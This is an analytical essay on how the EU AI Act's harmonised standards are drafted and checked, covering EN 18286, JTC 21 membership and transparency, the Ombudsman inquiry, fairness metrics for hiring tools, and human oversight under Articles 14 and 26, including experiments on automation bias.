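CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026, the quality management standard for Article 17 of the EU AI Act, on 12 July 2026. The European Commission listed it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It was the first harmonised standard under the Act. The other requested standards were still unfinished a week later, when the European Parliament's research service updated its timeline, *AI Act*.

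CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces that "This standard changes everything." It changes rather less than that. The standard tells a provider how to set up, run and maintain a quality management system, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went out for comment in October 2025, gives a detailed picture of what this involves. A provider has to:

- identify the legal requirements that apply and plan how to comply with them
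- assign responsibilities, and provide resources and competent staff
- control design, testing, data, suppliers and later changes to the system
- monitor the system after sale, report serious incidents and correct faults
- keep records of all this and review whether the management system works

Nearly all of these are process requirements. A provider must have a way of testing its recruitment tool, for example, but the clauses do not set the share of qualified applicants that the tool may wrongly reject. The draft explains "quality" as compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers. This avoids the fault in ISO/IEC 42001, because a company cannot substitute its own objectives. But it also makes the standard depend on the meaning of Articles 9 to 15, which the unfinished standards are supposed to explain. Until they do, even a provider with an excellent system for achieving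 an "appropriate" level of accuracy has to work out for itself what that level is.

The draft of EN 18286 has an annex on consulting people about fundamental rights and estimating how a system affects people. The annex is informative, meaning that it gives guidance but adds no requirements. Smith points out that the drafters also deliberately avoided binding references to other standards and used informative tables instead. Companies can therefore choose their own technical methods, but following the standard does not commit them to any particular test of accuracy or robustness.

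Article 17 itself asks for a management system, so it would be unfair to criticise EN 18286 for being about process. Processes can also protect people. A provider that has to monitor its tool after sale is more likely to learn about the applicants over 55, and naming a responsible manager makes it clear who is accountable if the provider does nothing. The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped draft the standard, welcomed it in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) for turning legal requirements into practical processes that people can verify.

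The presumption of conformity has little effect for now. It covers only the parts of the Act that EN 18286 addresses, chiefly Article 17, and the legislators postponed Article 17 along with the rest. A company that adopts the standard today is preparing for a duty that starts in December 2027 at the earliest.

### How much of the delay was the cost of delegation?

The committees had a hard task. Bisconti and Galisai list problems that don't arise when writing a standard for lifts. Providers often rely on data that other people collected and documented badly, a small change in the data can sharply reduce a system's performance, and developers may update the system after its assessment. Experts do not yet agree on how to test for many of the properties that the Act requires. JTC 21 also had to start work while legislators were still changing the draft law, and the Commission's first deadline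 gave it less than two years.

The order in which the standards are appearing supports this explanation. The committee finished the quality management standard first, while the harder subjects of accuracy, robustness and human oversight remain open. Quality management is the most familiar of the ten subjects, because manufacturers have used ISO 9001, a general standard for it, since 1987. If the procedure alone were at fault, that familiarity should have helped less.

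But even this standard took more than three years from the Commission's request to its listing. The Joint Research Centre reported in 2024 that committee members had struggled to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover, "testing the limits of decision-making processes". Such delays are a drawback of delegating to a body that works by consensus. The Commission's own objections, first to ISO/IEC 42001 and then to the drafts, also delayed the standards, but without them companies might have received the presumption of conformity for managing risks to themselves.

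Article 41 gave the Commission an alternative. If suitable standards are missing, it can write its own "common specifications", which also carry a presumption of conformity. According to the Act's preamble (reproduced in Springlex, 2024), the Commission should first consider whether technical complexity caused the delay. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power, though it might issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. We therefore don't know whether officials would have been faster, but they would have had fewer engineers and the same lack of agreed tests.

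Legislators can write detailed rules quickly when they have a narrow target. The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent. Its preamble specifies which parts of the body count, excludes cartoons, and lists technical measures that could prevent misuse. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the regulation. But the legislators left the engineering standard vague, requiring "reasonable and adequate" safeguards from any provider whose system could foreseeably produce such images.

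The committees were probably late mostly because the work was difficult, but the law did not have to wait for them. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the Act allowed companies to prove compliance by other means. The legislators could have kept the original dates and let authorities be lenient with companies that made an honest attempt. This would have been hardest on smaller companies, which can least afford to develop their own proof of compliance, and national authorities were not ready to judge such proof. Postponing the duties spared companies that expense but left job applicants and borrowers exposed to the risks the duties were meant to reduce.

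## Who writes the European AI standards, and who can overrule them?

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards institutes from 34 countries, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. These institutes nominate the experts who write the AI Act's standards in the joint committee JTC 21. An institute usually has its own AI committee, which agrees on a national position and chooses whom to send. An engineer in Lyon who wants to work on the accuracy standard therefore applies to AFNOR. A company with offices in several countries can apply in each of them.

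### From draft to standard

The Danish institute runs JTC 21's secretariat, and the experts do the writing in five working groups. A standard normally goes through these steps:

1. The experts in a working group agree on a draft by consensus.
2. The national institutes open the draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment.
3. The working group considers the comments and revises the draft.
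4. The national institutes hold a formal vote, in which large countries count for more than small ones.
5. CEN and CENELEC ratify the standard and publish it.

Standards bodies define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues from any important interest, so it does not require unanimity. The convenor, who chairs the working group, judges when the group has reached it. The definition favours people who can attend meetings for years, because an objection is unlikely to count as "sustained" if nobody is there to repeat it.

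Since 2023, only institutes from the EU and the European Economic Area have been able to take the main decisions on standards the European Commission requests, so British and Turkish institutes cannot vote to adopt these standards, though their experts can help draft them. According to EUbusiness, the Commission argued that institutes from inside the area are best placed to consult all sides and respect EU values.

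In October 2025, when the AI standards were running late, CEN and CENELEC allowed drafts to go straight to publication after a successful enquiry, without a formal vote. They also asked a small group of existing experts to finish the most delayed drafts. The quality management standard still went to a vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a listing by the standards seller iTeh Standards.

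If a draft skips the vote, the enquiry is the last chance to object, and few people may notice that it is open. In June 2026 Norway's institute warned that the coming summer would determine how Europe uses AI, and it appealed to Norwegian businesses for comments. Røise (2026) reported in *Roper varsko om viktig høring* that the country's technology companies had little to say.

The Commission also has observers in JTC 21. It told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials were registered, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is carried out. They attend meetings, explain the law and point out problems that would prevent a standard from being listed in the EU's Official Journal. They do not draft or vote, but the experts have good reason to listen to them, since the Commission decides whether to list the finished standard.

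Outsiders can see very little of this work. CEN and CENELEC do not allow working documents to circulate outside the participating bodies. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates a free newsletter about the committee, and the newsletter had about 500 subscribers by early 2026. But ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers anyone who wants details of a standard to the national institutes, because all ongoing projects are confidential.

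Under the committee's code of conduct, anyone who uses information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes also may not identify the other participants or their employers without the participants' consent. Thomas Metzinger named the people he held responsible for removing the red lines from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. A member of JTC 21 who published a similar account without the consent of the people it named would break the code.

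There are some good reasons for secrecy. A company's employee can concede a point more easily if the concession won't be published under the company's name. Standards bodies also earn money by selling standards, and the European Commission argues that releasing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The commercial argument is a weak reason for withholding a list of the drafters' employers, however, because nobody buys a standard for that information.

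### Two counts of the members

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels organisation that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The Observatory had asked for lists of participants and received no answer, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an online account of its findings.

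The Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. It cited the results of a questionnaire about the experts' nationality, gender and interests, which a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025.

The two counts are closer than they look. In a group of 143, the Observatory's percentages come to about 79 people from companies and consultancies, 13 from civil society and 51 others. If those 51 were all academics, officials or independents, the Commission's four groups would have 64 members, or 45%, eight short of a majority. The other eight could be self-employed consultants whom the Observatory counted as consultants but who described themselves as independent in the questionnaire.

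The samples may also differ. The Commission did not say how many experts answered the questionnaire, and those who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to respond. Since the questionnaire covered the working groups, someone who belongs to several may have been counted more than once. The Observatory had no official list, so it may have missed people or misjudged whom they represented. Membership could also have changed between the two counts.

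Outsiders cannot check any of these explanations because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login. Commission officials can log in, but they see only which national institute appointed each expert. The Commission therefore has no official figures on how many experts work for companies, even though it has to judge whether the committee is balanced.

The Observatory's figure of 9% for civil society matters more than who has a majority. The Commission's answer does not contradict that figure, because "more than half" combines civil society with three other groups whose interests may differ. An academic may depend on research money from a technology company, and an official may want rules that suit the country's own industry. The counts also do not show who writes the drafts. An employee who works on standards full-time can write far more of a draft than several volunteers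 working in their spare time.

### Consumers, unions and small businesses

The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that would otherwise be weak in standards committees. The grants below are yearly averages that the Commission reported for their work on all standards, not only those for AI.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | EU grants | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
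| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work without joining technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group and is active in several working groups |

Other organisations take part without belonging to this group, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of public bodies that enforce equality law.

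These organisations have some influence. SBS is the convenor for some of the most important standards, which means it decides what a meeting discusses and when a question is settled. But SBS represents businesses. A small company may want protection from its larger competitors, and it may also want rules that are cheap and easy to meet. On the second point, it sides with those competitors rather than with the people its product affects.

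Only the national institutes have a formal vote, so none of the four does. The Commission acknowledged that they consider uneven participation at national level a handicap and struggle with the cost and length of the process. The grants total about €4.2 million a year for standards on everything from toys to lifts. A large AI company could pay for a team of standards specialists with a small part of its budget and have them concentrate on the drafts that affect its products.

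### Who can reject a standard?

A public authority can intervene at several points.

| Check | Who can start it | Use on AI standards so far |
|---|---|---|
| Review before listing | The Commission | It rejected ISO/IEC 42001, criticised the drafts in 2025 and listed EN 18286 in October 2026 |
| Formal objection | An EU government or the European Parliament | None known |
| Common specifications | The Commission | None |
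| Interpretation by the EU's Court of Justice | Usually a national court with a case that depends on the standard | None known |

The Commission's review has been the main check on AI standards. For many other products, the Commission uses outside consultants to assess standards, but for AI it relies on its own staff and the Joint Research Centre. The Commission cannot rewrite a standard's technical content, so it might have to list one that covers what the law requires even if its officials would have chosen a stricter test.

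A government or the Parliament can object if it thinks a standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission, which approved the standard, then decides whether to keep it in the Official Journal, keep it with restrictions or withdraw it. In 2015 Germany objected to EU standards for wooden floors and sports surfaces because they lacked methods for assessing emissions of dangerous substances. The Commission kept the standards listed with restrictions, but these did not satisfy Germany, which sued and lost. EN 18286 has been listed for less than two months, so governments have had little time to find faults in it.

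Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write common specifications if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something that does not comply with the request. It can also do so if the standards do too little to address concerns about fundamental rights. Representatives of the national governments vote on common specifications but not on standards, which makes common specifications easier to defend on democratic grounds.

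### What the courts have decided

The Court of Justice became involved in standards because of a dispute over a cracked building in Dublin. The Irish company James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The companies disagreed about whether the stone had met a European standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text that a private organisation had written.

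In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal, because such a standard is part of EU law. It relied partly on the Commission's control of the process, including the "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work. It also ruled that the presumption attached to a standard did not bind the Irish judges when they decided whether the stone was of good enough quality under the contract. A customer who sues an AI supplier over a faulty product might make a similar argument, although the details would depend on national law.

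If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them without paying. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards, three about toys and one about nickel released from products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest required disclosure. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect standards.

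The Commission accepts that it must disclose listed standards, which have included EN 18286 since 14 October 2026. But it argues that a draft has no legal effect and that the ruling therefore does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The Court has not decided this point, as the European Ombudsman noted in April 2026 in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. If the Commission is right, the public has a right to read a standard only when it is too late to influence it. People can comment on the draft during the enquiry, but they do not find out which alternatives the experts rejected, or why.

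### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, require consultants to disclose their clients, and improve the balance of interests. It modelled these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her letter to the Commission, which the European Ombudsman published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the standards bodies would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about safety and rights. The Commission had told the Observatory that it was not responsible for what standards bodies produce or how. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the Court's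 rulings.

In its reply, the Commission complained that the Observatory had quoted it incompletely. It accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, but said the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content. It rejected applying the rules for expert groups to the committee because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Companies that sell AI systems could not make that declaration, so the committee would lose their expertise.

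This is a good argument against excluding companies, but not against disclosure. The committee could let an AI company's employee write a standard and still tell the public who the employer is. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), says the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, had meaningfully reviewed their standards, and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho nevertheless stressed the importance of transparency and suggested ways to encourage the standards bodies to open up their procedures. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency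 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the result two days later.

The Ombudsman's decision clears the Commission, but it does not find that JTC 21 is balanced, because the Ombudsman examines the conduct of EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. The suggestions are not binding, so whether anything changes depends on the Commission and how much pressure it is willing to put on the standards bodies.

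It may soon have more power to do so. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one on European standardisation. The proposal aims for faster work and more representation for smaller companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, an article for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, Adach (2026) reports that the proposal also adds requirements on transparency and inclusiveness and deals with common specifications. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, so it may come too late for the current AI drafts.

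### Should engineers decide what is fair?

Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, called it "deeply problematic" to delegate public policy on AI to a private body. His objection would apply even to a perfectly balanced committee of experts, because it would have no mandate from voters to decide how much discrimination a recruitment tool may produce.

EU law has long limited the powers that public institutions can delegate to private bodies. In the 1950s, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community let private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers for scrap metal. An Italian company, Meroni, refused to pay, and in 1958 the Court ruled that the executive could delegate clearly defined powers that it could supervise, but not a wide discretion to make policy. Lawyers disagree about whether this ruling limits harmonised standards, which are formally voluntary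 and need the Commission's approval. If it does, the legality of the AI standards depends largely on whether JTC 21 is filling in technical details or making the discretionary choices that Anjinho described.

The Commission answers that the legislature has already made the political decisions and left only technical details to experts. Its checklist includes criteria against standards that interpret legal requirements. Defenders of the system can add that companies may use methods other than the standards, and that judges still decide whether someone suffered discrimination.

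This division works when the law contains an answer that engineers can look up or calculate. It is less convincing for bias, as Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, shows with an invented recruitment tool. Suppose 100 people in blue shoes and 100 in red shoes apply for jobs, and employers have long discriminated against red shoes. Of the applicants, 50 with blue shoes and 20 with red shoes are qualified. The tool could treat the groups equally in several senses:

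- It recommends the same share of each group.
- It finds the same share of the qualified people in each group.
- It wrongly recommends the same share of the unqualified people in each group.
- Its recommendations are equally reliable, so that a recommended person is as likely to be qualified in one group as in the other.

Now suppose that the tool finds 80% of the qualified applicants and wrongly recommends 10% of the unqualified ones, whatever their shoes.

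| | Blue shoes | Red shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants recommended | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants recommended | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| All applicants recommended | 45 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Share of those recommended who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The tool makes each kind of error at the same rate in both groups. Yet it recommends almost twice as many people with blue shoes, and an employer has more reason to doubt its recommendation of someone with red shoes. Better engineering would remove only part of this conflict. A tool that never recommended an unqualified person could be equally reliable for both groups, but it would still recommend more people with blue shoes if it found the same share of the qualified people in each group.

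Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most. The AI Act requires providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but neither the legislators nor JTC 21 has chosen a measure of equality. JTC 21's draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. According to Napolitano, it requires a provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, race and age. The provider must then choose and justify a measure for each risk, and set error limits before testing so that it cannot adjust them to fit the results.

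So the engineers have mostly left the fundamental-rights question to the company. To the critics, this is hardly an improvement, because a committee at least has to hear from consumers and unions and hold a public enquiry, while a company can choose its measure of fairness in private. The draft's procedure still has some value, because an authority can later hold the company to the reasons and limits it wrote down.

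But applicants have no right to see those reasons in advance. The choices go into a "bias profile", which is part of the documentation for authorities. Most providers of recruitment tools assess their own systems. The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output but only recommends testing real-world effects on people. Requiring companies to publish their measures and error limits would place little burden on them, but legislators would probably have to impose that requirement, since the Act does not.

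Equality bodies can still overrule a company's idea of fairness afterwards. In 2025 the Dutch and French bodies both found that Facebook's system for delivering job advertisements discriminated by sex. In France, women were 93% of the people shown advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those shown advertisements for mechanics, although the advertisers had not asked for either sex. Meta argued that its system was meant to reach the people most likely to be interested. Both bodies rejected this argument without needing a technical standard, but they acted only after Global Witness, a campaign group, investigated the system and complained.

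## What has "human oversight" come to require?

A system at Facebook showed the preschool jobs to women and the mechanics' jobs to men without any employee deciding that it should. International texts on AI commonly respond to that kind of problem by calling for human oversight, but they leave much of what it requires open. The OECD wants oversight "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art", as quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. UNESCO's members agreed that a person or legal entity must always be responsible for what a system does, but that people may choose to cede control to it in limited contexts.

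The EU's expert group was more concrete in 2019. It described three arrangements, which In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* explains for lawyers. For a recruitment tool, they might look like this:

- With a human in the loop, a person takes an active part in each decision. A recruiter reads every application before the company rejects anyone.
- With a human on the loop, the system decides and a person monitors it. The recruiter watches the rejections and steps in when they look odd.
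- With a human in command, a person decides when and how to use the system. The head of personnel might limit the tool to a first sift, or drop it.

These protect an applicant to very different degrees, yet a company could call any of them human oversight. The group thought having a person intervene in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable.

### What the provider has to build

The AI Act made oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, but it does not specify which of the three arrangements is required either. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a web page with the law as amended in July 2026, begins with a general duty for providers to design systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has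 met the Act's other requirements. It must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

The article does not define "effectively". It lets the provider build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. The provider of a hiring tool could, for example, hide the tool's recommendation until the recruiter has recorded an opinion, or tell employers to have a colleague review every rejection.

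The article then lists five things the overseer must be able to do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking whether a company meets such requirements. An auditor can go through a checklist, or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure what they catch. The table shows both methods applied to the list.

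| What the overseer must be able to do | What a checklist would record | What a test would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Attendance at a training course | How many planted faults the overseer notices |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | A warning in the manual | How often the overseer accepts a wrong recommendation |
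| Interpret its output correctly | An explanation of the scores | Whether overseers draw the right conclusion from a score |
| Ignore, override or reverse its output | An override button | How many wrong outputs the overseer overrides, and how many correct ones |
| Stop it safely | A stop button | How long the overseer takes to stop it in a drill |

The wording of Article 14 fits the checklist better. Providers must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to carry out oversight tasks, so a provider can comply even if the overseers do them badly. The requirement is weakest for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, because overseers only have to be able to "remain aware" of it. In its summary of the law, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) instead lists "prevention of automation bias", which is much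 harder to achieve.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 is most precise about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

An inspector can easily check that two people reviewed a match, but the second reviewer helps only if the two don't make all the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one in five false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one in 25, but if the same lookalikes fool them both, they will still confirm one in five.

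The rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception removes the protection where people may need it most.

### What the employer has to do

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also follow the provider's instructions. But the third paragraph, which activeMind.legal's *Article 26* reproduces in full, preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

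Under the European Commission's criteria, product standards cannot prescribe how many reviewers a customer employs. The closest Article 26 comes to filling this gap is requiring that reviewers have the "necessary support". An authority could reasonably decide that this includes enough time to read an application, but the article doesn't specify how much. A provider could recommend four minutes per application in its instructions, though it has little reason to, since employers buy such tools to save time.

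Dividing the duties this way makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. If recruiters keep approving unfair rejections, the provider can point to its override button and its warning about automation bias, and the employer can point to its training course and to the provider's instructions. Both may have met their duties. Neither article applies to recruitment tools until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

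### The draft standard and the Commission's guidance

According to an older project page from the Serbian standards institute ISS, JTC 21 originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, prEN 18229-1. It has since given oversight a separate draft, prEN 18229-3. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review may come too late for a rejected job applicant, because someone else may already have the job.

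If people intervene only after an alert, oversight depends on the system detecting when human help is needed. The EU's data protection supervisor warns against assuming that it will, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. One of the supervisor's examples is a symptom checker used in Britain's health service that failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks, so a doctor waiting for an alert in those cases would not have received one.

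Several of the draft's headings address weaknesses in Article 14. Its clauses cover how quickly an overseer has to react, overload, and what to do when nobody can intervene in real time. For biometric systems, they also cover technical measures to prevent unreviewed matches and ways to keep the reviewers independent of each other.

Another clause is called "Testing for automation bias". It shares a page with the clauses before and after it, so it is probably too short to contain a detailed test method with a minimum score. It is unclear from the heading alone whether providers must show that overseers catch errors. DIN lists the German edition at €105.20 and gives 7 October 2026 as the date the comment period closed.

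The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems count as high-risk, so they do not settle what human oversight requires. Guidance on the duties themselves was still to follow, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. The Commission had planned to issue it in 2026, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, had already issued its own recommendations in its *Human oversight guideline* in December 2025, and promised to update them as the standards develop.

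Under the draft guidelines, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). An employer therefore cannot avoid the Act's other requirements by having a recruiter approve each of a hiring tool's rejections.

### Does anyone have to prove that it works?

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires proof that overseers catch errors or sets a minimum share of errors they must catch. An authority could still argue that nobody can call oversight "effective" without testing it. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", because a company can always explain afterwards why its arrangement was the best possible.

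They do not recommend testing everything, because good experiments need specialists and a result from one workplace may not hold in another or after the system is updated. As a compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and testing the overseers only when the answers are unclear. This would keep costs down, but it relies on the checklist to reveal problems. An employer with a training course, a manual and an override button would give clear answers and so avoid the test, even if its overseers were ineffective.

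Airports use a cheaper method, in which software inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage and supervisors record how many the security staff notice. An employer could similarly mix invented applicants, each with a wrong recommendation, into a recruiter's normal work. This would show how often the recruiter accepts an obvious mistake, but it would be less useful for detecting subtle discrimination, where a single rejection may look reasonable.

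### What overseers do in experiments

For a European Commission Joint Research Centre study of human oversight, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each participant made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game that involved repaying money. Participants earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

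One group of 460 participants decided without help. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those given advice which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Participants without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

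Yet the participants often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. An auditor who only counted how often people overrode the generic AI would have thought the oversight was working, even though the overrides did not remove the discrimination.

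The experiment is limited because participants earned only about €4 to €6 from their choices and nobody's career was at stake. Interviews with 13 participants suggest that real workplaces may be worse in one respect, because interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. The European Commission (2025) accepted its researchers' conclusion and called human oversight alone "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

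An American experiment found that people followed AI much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 online participants four minutes to choose three of five invented candidates for interview. Two were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and one was plainly unqualified. The researchers made the other four about equally good. They analysed 1,526 of these choices across 16 occupations.

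The table shows how often participants chose more White than non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| The AI's advice | Participants who favoured White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Recommends both groups equally | 49% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% |
| Recommends only White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favours non-White candidates | 25% |
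| Recommends only non-White candidates | 9% |

The moderate bias towards White candidates came from tests of real language models. In that condition, the AI favoured White candidates about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time, so human review removed none of the bias. Participants resisted slightly when the AI recommended only one group. Even those who rated the advice as poor often followed it.

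Wilson and colleagues did not test recruiters, and their result may overstate the problem in practice because the candidates were equally qualified. Participants could follow the AI without choosing a weaker candidate, so it was reasonable to use its advice to break a tie. But employers often have several good candidates for one job, and a small bias in how they break ties can exclude many people from one group.

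Both experiments also suggest one reason individual overseers struggle to notice discrimination. A recommendation to prefer one good candidate over another does not look biased by itself. The bias becomes visible only when somebody compares hundreds of decisions, and the person reviewing a single application never sees them together.

### Can oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required the human contribution to be "meaningful".

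Green argues that oversight policies assume people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although research shows that they mostly cannot. He concludes that oversight gives the public little protection but gives agencies an answer to their critics, which helps them adopt systems that nobody would trust to run alone. When such a system causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

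Recent experiments support the claim about people's abilities, at least for discrimination. The claim about agencies is harder to test because it depends on whether an agency would have abandoned a system if it could not promise oversight. Some agencies would probably have bought the system anyway, without a reviewer. Green's criticism applies less to the AI Act than to a policy that relies on oversight alone, because the Act also imposes duties on data, accuracy and risk management, and having a human reviewer does not exempt a system from them.

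Article 26 makes training compulsory for overseers, and better training is a common proposal for improving oversight. Expertise does seem to help, but not enough. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions supposedly from an AI. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time, and very experienced ones 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20% and 46%. Wilson and colleagues tried a short test of unconscious associations, like those companies use in bias training. It seemed to shift choices by up to 13 percentage points, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

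Another reply is to focus human attention where it matters most, as in the invented welfare office whose reviewers see only uncertain claims. Some of the best evidence for this comes from breast screening. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In the control group, two radiologists normally read each scan. In the other group, an AI system scored the scans, then two radiologists read those with high scores and one read the rest. This group needed 44% fewer readings, and the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group.

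The AI also marked suspicious areas on the scans, so selective review does not explain all of the improvement. Hospitals can also find out whether their overseers were right more easily than employers can, because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent later, while an employer rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done.

The third reply is to make an institution responsible for oversight instead of a single reviewer. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring outcomes for bias, reviewing how people use their override power, and giving them feedback. An employer could compare rejection rates by sex and age every month, which would reveal patterns that no individual recruiter could see.

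This reply largely concedes Green's point. Green also wants institutional oversight, but would start earlier. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and the public would then review both before approving the system. The AI Act does not go that far. Public review would be slow, and it suits a welfare agency better than a company with 20 employees. But even a small company could ask its supplier for evidence that recruiters notice the tool's mistakes.

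### When does a score count as a decision?

While the committee works on its standard, courts have been answering a related question under an older law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, generally protects people from decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such decisions only in certain cases, such as when the person has explicitly consented, and it usually has to offer human review. Unlike under the AI Act, adding a person to the process can exempt a company from this rule.

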